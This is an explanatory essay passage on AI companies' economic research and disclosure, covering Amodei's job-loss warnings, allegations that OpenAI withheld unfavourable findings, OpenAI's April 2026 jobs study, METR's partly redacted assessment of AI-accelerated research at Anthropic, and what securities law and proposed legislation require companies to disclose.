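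Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs is harder to test against the paper, because the model doesn't distinguish junior from senior staff. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent in the extreme scenario. If every lost job were entry-level, the losses would equal half of all entry-level jobs only if those jobs made up 43 percent of cognitive work. Evidence of weaker hiring among young people supports the direction of his warning, but it is far from showing a loss of half.

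### Whether the warnings serve the company

Critics have accused Amodei of advertising. A CNN column (2025) responding to his first warning called him a salesman with an interest in making his product "appear inevitable and so powerful it's scary", and noted that he spoke days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude. In the same column, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban objected that the United States once had more than 2 million secretaries, and that new companies with new jobs would again raise total employment. Cuban is in effect predicting a high value for the new-tasks input, which is zero in the extreme scenario.

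His softer tone in May 2026 also drew suspicion. Fortune (2026) suggested that either new evidence had changed his mind or predictions of a jobs "bloodbath" had become too politically damaging. But if both frightening and reassuring statements count as proof of self-interest, nothing he says could count against the accusation.

Anthropic has not answered the charge directly in its economic publications. Anthropic says in its June policy framework that it is not seeking job displacement and that the main challenge is to share the gains from AI widely. Amodei has defended his bluntness by urging companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk. McCrory told Brown that scenarios are useful because people can plan for them and influence which one occurs.

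Some of the company's actions are hard to explain as salesmanship. An advertiser would have little reason to publish a scenario in which AI hardly matters, or to let its head of economics report that the predicted job losses have not appeared. At Harvard, McCrory also discussed a tax on AI use, which would raise the price of Anthropic's product, and likened it to a carbon tax that discourages excessive adoption.

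Anthropic may still have a commercial motive, since a range from modest to extreme scenarios lets it appear cautious to economists and revolutionary to investors. But the working paper is easier to trust than Amodei's interviews because outsiders can change its inputs and see how the results change, whereas he does not give inputs for his predictions. If he stated how much of the economy's work he expects AI to do by 2030, how much of that it will do alone, and how many new tasks it will create, economists could check whether unemployment of 10 to 20 percent follows.

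## The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Critics accuse Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating how many jobs AI will destroy, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faces the opposite accusation. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with unfavourable findings, and that at least two members of its economics team had left as a result. OpenAI denies suppressing research. Nobody has publicly identified a specific forecast that the company withheld or dropped, and much of the evidence for the accusation comes from unnamed sources.

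### From "GPTs are GPTs" to a chief economist

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) was OpenAI's first well-known economic paper, and three of its four authors worked at the company. It estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent. The title is a pun on the paper's argument that generative pretrained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies like printing or the steam engine. Acemoglu and Arnon both took their exposure figures from this paper's task grades.

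Most of the exposure depended on software that developers had yet to write. Workers could do about 15 percent of all tasks much faster at the same quality with a language model alone, and 47 to 56 percent with software built on top of it. By the human graders' scores, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone. Adding such software, and models that handle images and other media, raised that share to as much as 49 percent.

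These are estimates of exposure, and Eloundou and colleagues state that they "do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline". OpenAI's best-known economic paper, released more than two years before WIRED's report, therefore did not make a forecast.

Pamela Mishkin, one of the four authors, went on to lead OpenAI's economic research team. The team was part of AGI Readiness, a group under Miles Brundage that worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024, and the group's economists moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor and former White House official whom the company had just appointed as its first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment in the "Global Affairs" section of its website and listed "insights on longer-term labor market trends"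 among his research subjects. It also expected his work to help businesses grow and to serve developers who build on its models.

Brundage left the same week, after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote of the company's limits on publishing that "for me the constraints have become too much". Journalists now often quote this as an early sign of the later dispute, but the full post is milder. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's. He also wanted more time for other research and hoped to become less biased. He named no paper that OpenAI had blocked and did not say the limits affected economics in particular.

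Fortune (2024) discussed his complaint alongside an earlier incident, in which chief executive Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. The incident shows some sensitivity to criticism among OpenAI's leaders, though again the criticism was not about economic research.

### Cunningham's departure and WIRED's report

Tom Cunningham, the economist who thinks that people disagree more about AI than about economics, left Chatterji's team in September 2025. WIRED then reported, citing its sources, that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives a fairly full account of WIRED's report. The harsher phrase "propaganda arm" is a paraphrase by the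 journalist Frank Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

Most of the other allegations are anonymous. According to Landymore, four sources told WIRED that at least two people had left the team in frustration. Insiders and outside experts said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on job losses and preferred to promote good news, such as a finding that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. An economist who used to work with OpenAI complained that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology.

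Having four sources makes the account more credible than one would, and the second resignation gives it some support. But in the published summaries, none of the four describes a specific result that OpenAI held back. They could be wrong about why any particular draft wasn't published, even if they are right about the mood in the team.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name in damage control for President Bill Clinton. An economist with an unfavourable result therefore works two levels below the person who has to defend the company when politicians read it. This doesn't prove that Lehane has ever blocked a paper.

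Landymore's example of suspiciously glowing research is a September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which Chatterji led. Cunningham was one of its seven authors, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the story. He may have objected to how OpenAI presented the study, or to what happened to other work. Neither Landymore nor eWeek explains which.

Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to his concerns in a message on the company's internal chat. WIRED saw this message directly, so its wording is better established than the farewell note's. Kwon did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but he argued that it should also "build solutions", because it puts AI into the world and is therefore "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

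Kwon may have meant only that a company that predicts job losses should help the people who lose their jobs. That is a reasonable request, and Anthropic's policy framework does something similar. But if managers made it a condition for publishing, it would delay only unfavourable findings. A paper showing that AI saves people an hour a day needs no solution and could be published at once, while a paper on unemployment would have to wait for a policy proposal that the company is willing to support. The quoted parts of the message do not show that OpenAI imposed such a condition.

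In response, OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies possible disruptions as well as benefits. His first claim is easy to believe, because OpenAI has since published several more studies and now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. But the sources complained about which findings get published, and a team can publish more research while becoming more selective about its findings.

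OpenAI had motives for caution. Landymore points to its huge contracts for computing power and to reports that it plans to sell shares to the public. It also had a political motive, since David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" over its warnings about jobs. But a dramatic forecast might have impressed investors. The motives for caution make the allegation plausible, but OpenAI would have had them whether or not anyone held back a paper.

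### Whether OpenAI dropped a long-run forecast

The best public clue comes from Cunningham (2025), *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, published on 6 October 2025, soon after he left OpenAI. He complained that hardly anyone had forecast what strong AI would do to output, wages and employment. He knew of "just two very concrete" forecasts, Korinek and Suh's scenarios and Epoch AI's GATE model, and asked readers whether he had missed any. Neither comes from an AI company. He suggested paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most convincing.

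Cunningham presented the shortage as a general failure to do the work, and compared it to collecting samples of Covid without developing a theory of how epidemics spread. Someone who had just seen a finished forecast suppressed might have written a different post. This suggests that OpenAI's economists had no long-run forecast to suppress, or at least none that Cunningham thought worth hinting at. The evidence is weak, though, because a former employee may not be free to mention unpublished work.

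OpenAI presumably has internal sales projections, since it could hardly sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars without estimating future demand. Turning those projections into an employment forecast would require assumptions about wages, new tasks and how quickly people change jobs, and there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI did this.

Cunningham now works at METR. His staff page mentions his research on ChatGPT use and his current work on measuring AI's abilities and modelling research feedback. In August 2026, according to METR, he and Nate Rush examined whether language models have sped up discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. His work now covers some of the inputs that a long-run forecast needs.

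### Later departures

Zoë Hitzig, who also co-wrote the ChatGPT study, resigned in February 2026 for a different reason. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she objected to ads in ChatGPT and feared that the company was losing interest in the larger problems AI poses for society. Her resignation is part of a wider argument about OpenAI's commercial direction and should not be counted as evidence that the company suppressed economic research.

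The same month, OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, which had been due to take over some of the AGI Readiness group's projects in 2024. The Mission Alignment team's head, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. He left around July, and OpenAI had not named a replacement when AInauten, a German AI news site, reported his exit. The site sees a pattern of product and politics gaining influence whenever such people leave, but concedes that one departure doesn't prove a crisis.

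Two OpenAI groups assigned to think about the distant future have closed since October 2024, and the futurist post appears to be empty. Neither group was an economic forecasting unit after the economists moved to Chatterji, and nobody has reported that Achiam was preparing an economic forecast. But the closures make it less clear who at OpenAI would now produce one.

### How far ahead OpenAI's 2026 research looks

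OpenAI's economic publications in 2026 mostly concern the present or the next few years. Its data on ChatGPT use cover the recent past, and its Global Affairs newsletter, *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), covers current opinion. In the newsletter's survey of 5,060 people, workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were no more worried about losing their jobs than most other workers, but they wanted more say over how their employers use AI. The survey used the economics team's risk categories, so the two departments' published work does overlap.

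*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) has the longest horizon of the economics team's jobs studies, at two to three years for demand. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* applies the same method to Europe, where a smaller share of jobs falls into the group with the most potential for early automation. Both versions warn that their categories are not forecasts.

Another series, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, has a wider subject. It began on 20 August 2026 and included October essays on the future of the firm and on people as "the eternal complement". OpenAI calls the essays "perspectives" on the next economy and lists them with its news rather than its economic research. They do not replace an official forecast, which would give numbers and dates that someone could later check.

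OpenAI is more willing to give dates for the technology. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date falls within the period of Richmond's study of jobs, which runs from April 2026 to somewhere between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. But Richmond still relies on 2023 grades by Eloundou and colleagues to measure what AI can do. If OpenAI meets its target, the study will have described the 2028 job market on the basis of much weaker AI than is in use by then.

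### The April 2026 jobs study

Richmond argues that exposure alone is a poor guide to which jobs are at risk, and adds two measures. The first is whether the job needs a human, because of the law, a personal relationship or physical work. Court reporters, for example, are among the most exposed occupations, but in most US jurisdictions a person has to certify the transcript. The second is how much demand grows when the price falls. Richmond had OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 estimate both for 921 occupations.

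When AI makes work cheaper, employment can rise if customers buy enough more of it. Suppose AI lets an occupation produce the same output with 10 percent less labour, and the price falls by 10 percent. If customers then buy 15 percent more, the occupation needs 3.5 percent more workers (1.15 × 0.90). If they buy only 4 percent more, it needs about 6 percent fewer. Employment grows only if sales rise by more than about 11 percent. Demand for the work of graphic designers and software developers is among the most responsive to price, and demand for firefighters' work is among the least. Anthropic's scenarios exclude this kind of employment growth.

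The model's estimates of demand are the least certain part of the calculation, as Richmond acknowledges. For teachers, GPT-5.4 estimated an elasticity of demand between 0.3 and 0.45, while Richmond cites a published estimate of 0.72 from Wisconsin. Underestimating the elasticity would make the outlook for jobs look worse, so such an error would not support the idea that OpenAI skews its numbers towards good news.

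Richmond then sorts occupations into four groups. The fifth column of the table divides the fourth by the third.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Task time AI could affect | Part of task time matched by ChatGPT use | Matched part as a share of exposed time | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
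| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The press took the study as reassurance. Axios headlined its story *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). Kollmeyer, in an article carried by the financial site Morningstar, wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk, and that most of those were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. The second claim is a misreading. Richmond does expect many highly exposed jobs to change or expand, but those are in the second and third groups, and the 18 percent are the jobs left over.

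The figures are less comforting with the second group included, where Richmond expects people to remain necessary but employment may still decline. Together the first two groups cover 42 percent of jobs, or about 62 million, while only 12 percent are in the group that could grow. Richmond doesn't estimate how many jobs any group will lose, so the 62 million figure isn't a forecast of job losses. Still, it's hard to describe the study as an attempt by OpenAI to hide bad news.

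Both OpenAI and the press emphasised the finding that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in the jobs at highest risk as in the safest ones. Richmond treats this as confirmation that the groups are meaningful. But most of the difference arises because the riskiest jobs contain more than three times as much work that AI could affect. As a share of that work, use is nearly the same, at 26 percent in the riskiest jobs and 23 percent in the safest.

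The usage figures also don't measure how far automation has gone. Richmond compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its share of American working time. If a task takes up 2 percent of working time but only 1 percent of work-related ChatGPT use, it counts as half realised. Those shares would stay the same even if everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for everything. Richmond plans to track growth from the first set of results, which should help. The data also cover only consumer accounts, so they miss AI that companies have built into their own systems, where it is most likely to do a whole task without a worker.

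Richmond reports that unemployment rose most among the workers who should have been safest, much as the SIEPR brief found with a different measure. Richmond concludes that AI's effect on the overall labour market is still hard to identify.

The study covers the long run only briefly. Richmond writes that AI might eventually make some work so cheap and plentiful that demand can't keep up and employment falls. Richmond calls this a potentially critical part of AI's long-run effects but doesn't estimate how large it would be or when it would happen. The conclusion adds that "our ability to forecast far into the future is limited". Everyone who has tried has faced this limit, and the economists whose long-run models appear above dealt with it by publishing several scenarios. The gap in the study is hardly an oversight, since Chatterji warns in the foreword against "understating long-run impact".

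### When only the favourable studies appear

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published study is correct. Suppose a company studies AI's effect on employment in ten industries. Employment rises by 2 percent in five of them and falls by 2 percent in the other five, so the average effect is zero. If the company publishes only the five favourable studies, readers will see an average gain of 2 percent, and they will find no errors when they check the data and calculations in each one. Running a hundred studies instead of ten would make the problem worse, because readers would then see fifty papers supporting the same wrong answer.

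A reader can still learn that AI raised employment in five industries, but not whether those industries are typical. Knowing that the company ran ten studies would help a good deal. If the five missing results are all zero or worse, the average across all ten is at most 1 percent. If none of the five is worse than a 6 percent fall, the average is at least −2 percent.

Without that number, a run of good results is hard to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the company publishes everything or only favourable results. If half of all such studies turn out well, a company that publishes everything would produce five good results in a row about 3 percent of the time, so the reader can be about 97 percent sure that this company is publishing selectively. If nine in ten turn out well, it would do so 59 percent of the time, and the reader can be only 63 percent sure. To detect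 selective publication, the reader therefore already needs a fair idea of how often such studies turn out well.

A well-documented real case in medicine closely matches the example. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the records that drug companies had to submit to the US regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36 trials, and they published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51 percent. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer paid for them.

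The comparison with OpenAI has limits. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed, whereas an AI company may gain from either a dramatic forecast or a mild one. OpenAI has also published findings that it would have dropped under the rule in the example, including most of the 2023 paper and a list of occupations at risk. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become more guarded, which is a weaker claim than total suppression and harder to test. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because they had the regulator's records, and nobody outside OpenAI has anything comparable.

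Bias can also arise without anyone blocking a paper. Brundage wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure his own analysis contained some bias. He thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He also noticed that people tend to dismiss warnings about rapid progress from inside the industry as hype, which gives a company's economists another reason to keep to safer topics.

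OpenAI's choice of research topics matters most for long-run forecasts. Its published work supports conclusions about what people use ChatGPT for and, with the reservations above, about which occupations may come under pressure first. It contains almost nothing a treasury could use to forecast wages, growth or tax revenue in the 2030s. The absence of an alarming long-run forecast is not evidence that OpenAI's economists expect mild effects or that they privately expect severe ones. If companies had to register their studies, as drug companies must register trials, outsiders could see which papers OpenAI had started and then dropped, but not which questions it had never asked anyone to study.

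## Outside access to company evidence

In late summer 2026, Anthropic let a team from METR, which measures how long a software task AI can complete, study the company from the inside for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

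### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The company also showed METR its forecasts of how a future model would perform.

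The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. METR learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos models, in otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the access seems to have changed their minds.

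Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. Any evaluator that works by invitation risks losing access if it criticises a company, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could jeopardise its own future access to AI companies.

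The November terms were still better than those in September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final wording. In November, Anthropic could only remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on missing information. This was an improvement because readers can allow for a gap that the evaluator points out, but they can't tell when a company has softened a sentence.

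### How METR estimated the speed-up

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
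| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range is a better guide to how much is unknown. Most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later improvement look larger. The lower result for all developers could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks alone make a doubling plausible but far from certain. METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed,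 and the team was not unanimous.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher described trying many more ideas because programming each one no longer took a day or two, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

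In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for it to run, so personal speed can rise far more than the project's overall pace.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

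METR published a table of information it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A growth modeler would want almost exactly these items. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help to determine r, which determines whether research feedback speeds up or fades. Details of bottlenecks would show whether AI research has the kind of weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect in the whole economy. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for forecasters, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

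Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. But publication would have let other economists try, and they might have noticed something that both teams missed.

In an earlier outside review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

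The public wording of Anthropic's August risk report was accurate but imprecise. It said that the pace of progress had risen "by less than a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A forecaster reading only the public version could not have told whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

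The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

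### Why growth forecasts depend on this number

Suppose that AI would be able to do every task in 20 years at the old pace of progress, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, and that the economy grows by 2 percent a year until full automation. The table shows the size of the economy after 25 years as a multiple of its size today. One column uses Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18 percent after full automation, and the other uses 4 percent, slightly more than the surveyed economists expect for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

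| Pace of AI progress | Years until full automation | Economy after 25 years, 18% growth after automation | Economy after 25 years, 4% growth after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 20 | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 15.4 | 6.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 14.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 times as fast | 6.7 | 23.7 times | 2.3 times |

The low and high ends of METR's range produce very different forecasts if automation leads to explosive growth, but nearly the same forecasts if weak links keep growth at 4 percent. The calculation assumes that faster progress on benchmarks brings forward the automation of nursing and construction by the same amount. METR's evidence cannot show this, because it comes from well-specified tasks.

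The table holds the pace of progress constant, but research feedback could make it rise. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, progress that would have taken ten years would take five. If it kept doubling every year, to four times and then eight times the old pace, the same progress would take two and a half years. METR's main estimate describes the past year, so it is not enough to tell these paths apart.

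Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She starts from the fact that AI improves through both more computing power and better software. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software contributed two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times.

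Better software requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much work, because the pace rises with the square root of the work. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

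Her figure is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but this agreement is weak support because one of the two figures comes from a chat poll. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, had less evidence in July. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, he inferred that AI coding tools made each researcher more than twice as productive, based on Anthropic's statement that staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Figures of 2 and 12 suggest very different amounts of research feedback, and most of the information needed to choose between them is inside the company.

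### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to describe its expectations to investors. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the American public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two amendments.

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.
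- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.
- **10 November.** It had decided that it met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the company may "observe or expect" the doubling. Allowing expectations is sensible because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts that nobody outside the company can examine. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it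 expected or when. Five days earlier, it had removed forecasts, among other items, from METR's assessment.

The day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report covers one model, while the amendment covers the direction of the company's research.

Securities law does not require a company to publish its forecasts. A company must disclose the main risks to investors, known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances, and any material facts needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An internal forecast of national unemployment would rarely be material unless the company expected job losses to affect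 its own business, for example by leading to a tax on AI use.

The law gives a company some reason to leave numbers out. Congress shielded many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits in 1995, but excluded those made in connection with an initial public offering. Investors who bought shares sold under a misleading registration statement can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a general warning about acceleration to a forecast with dates.

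Even so, the filing contains information that Anthropic could have left out of a voluntary publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is useful to a treasury estimating how much AI developers and their suppliers may need to borrow. He also interprets the filing to mean that automated AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after it finishes reviewing a filing, and those letters may show why the wording changed twice in fifteen days.

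### The data and research programmes that companies offer

Most outside economists will never get METR's level of access, but they can use the Anthropic Economic Index, OpenAI Signals and OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, all offered under terms the companies set. OpenAI Signals contains statistics on how people use ChatGPT. The Exchange gives selected researchers money and access to unpublished OpenAI data.

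| | Who chooses the questions | Who sees results first | Can the company stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic decides what to measure | Anthropic | It can withhold data, but cannot stop others from analysing what it has released |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI decides what to measure | OpenAI | The same |
| Economic Research Exchange | Researchers propose, OpenAI selects | The researchers, who share interim findings with OpenAI | Publication goes through an OpenAI review, with no stated limit |
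| METR's assessment | METR, within the access Anthropic allowed | METR, then Anthropic | It could remove non-public information, but METR controlled the conclusions |

The Economic Index and OpenAI Signals give outsiders the most freedom once the data are public. An economist can download the Economic Index's tables and publish an awkward finding without anyone's permission. But economists can only use the tables a company chooses to release. If a company reports what share of conversations involve coding, but not how that share differs between firms that are hiring and firms that are cutting staff, economists can learn little about jobs from its data.

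Researchers in the Exchange can answer more specific questions. OpenAI (2026) invited proposals in June, offering each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, or $70,000 in total over six months and $115,000 over a year. OpenAI lists 14 projects by 19 researchers in the first cohort. One of them, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, had already found in Danish records that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours, so OpenAI did not choose only researchers with findings favorable to its products.

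OpenAI suggested ten topics, including worker displacement, employers' hiring and market concentration, and accepted proposals on others. These are serious subjects, and several could produce unwelcome results. But OpenAI judges proposals partly on their relevance to its own team's priorities, and projects last between two and twelve months. None of the suggested topics is a long-run forecast. The closest is how AI changes research and innovation, which could at least provide evidence on research feedback.

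Researchers work with approved data under a non-disclosure agreement and never see users' conversations. They have to share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and join regular discussions of the results. This could improve the work, since OpenAI's staff know the quirks of their data, but it also means the company learns of a bad result months before the public does.

OpenAI promises researchers "independence in study design and analysis", but they must coordinate any publication with the company "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Accuracy, privacy and legality have reasonably clear tests, but "appropriate context" could mean a sentence explaining that the data leave out business customers or several rounds of changes to an unflattering conclusion.

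The published terms contain no veto, but they also give the researcher no right to publish if the two sides disagree, and they set no deadline for the review. Universities often insist on such a deadline in contracts with companies, typically a month or two. A project can meet the minimum requirement with a memo, which need not be public. OpenAI calls all these terms preliminary, and the signed agreements may be stricter or looser. It chose the projects no earlier than the end of July, so the programme has had little time to build a track record. Publishing the standard agreement would answer most of these questions.

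### What the law could require

Legislators have so far paid more attention to layoffs than to forecasts. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require listed companies, some private ones and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, largely because of AI. The department would publish summaries. The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

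Counting unfilled vacancies is a good idea, because AI may reduce employment through weaker hiring rather than layoffs. But the bill would require employers to report only on their own staff, so OpenAI would not have to report how many of its customers' workers AI had replaced. The figures would also cover the previous quarter, and AI developers would not have to disclose their forecasts, so a treasury would not learn what they expect in 2035.

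Employers may also be unable or unwilling to name AI as a cause of layoffs. In 2025, New York added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. By early 2026, according to press reports, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed the form had answered yes. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or the companies may not have wanted to admit that it did. Companies that want to look modern are instead tempted to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

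Other laws apply to AI developers directly. A guide by Miles Kodama, Michael Chen and Garrett Xu, listed in METR's *Notes*, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice. These rules are mainly about safety. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to send a state agency regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from AI they use internally. The law defines those risks by deaths, serious injuries and damage from a single incident, so gradual job losses don't count. Still, it shows that a government can require AI companies to report on unreleased models without making the details public, and a legislature could ask for economic information in the same way.

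A US congressional committee can also demand documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read METR's unredacted assessment. With a subpoena, a committee could obtain forecasts that a company already has and keep them confidential. This would not help if nobody at the company had ever written a long-run forecast, which may be true of OpenAI.

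### When secrecy is justified

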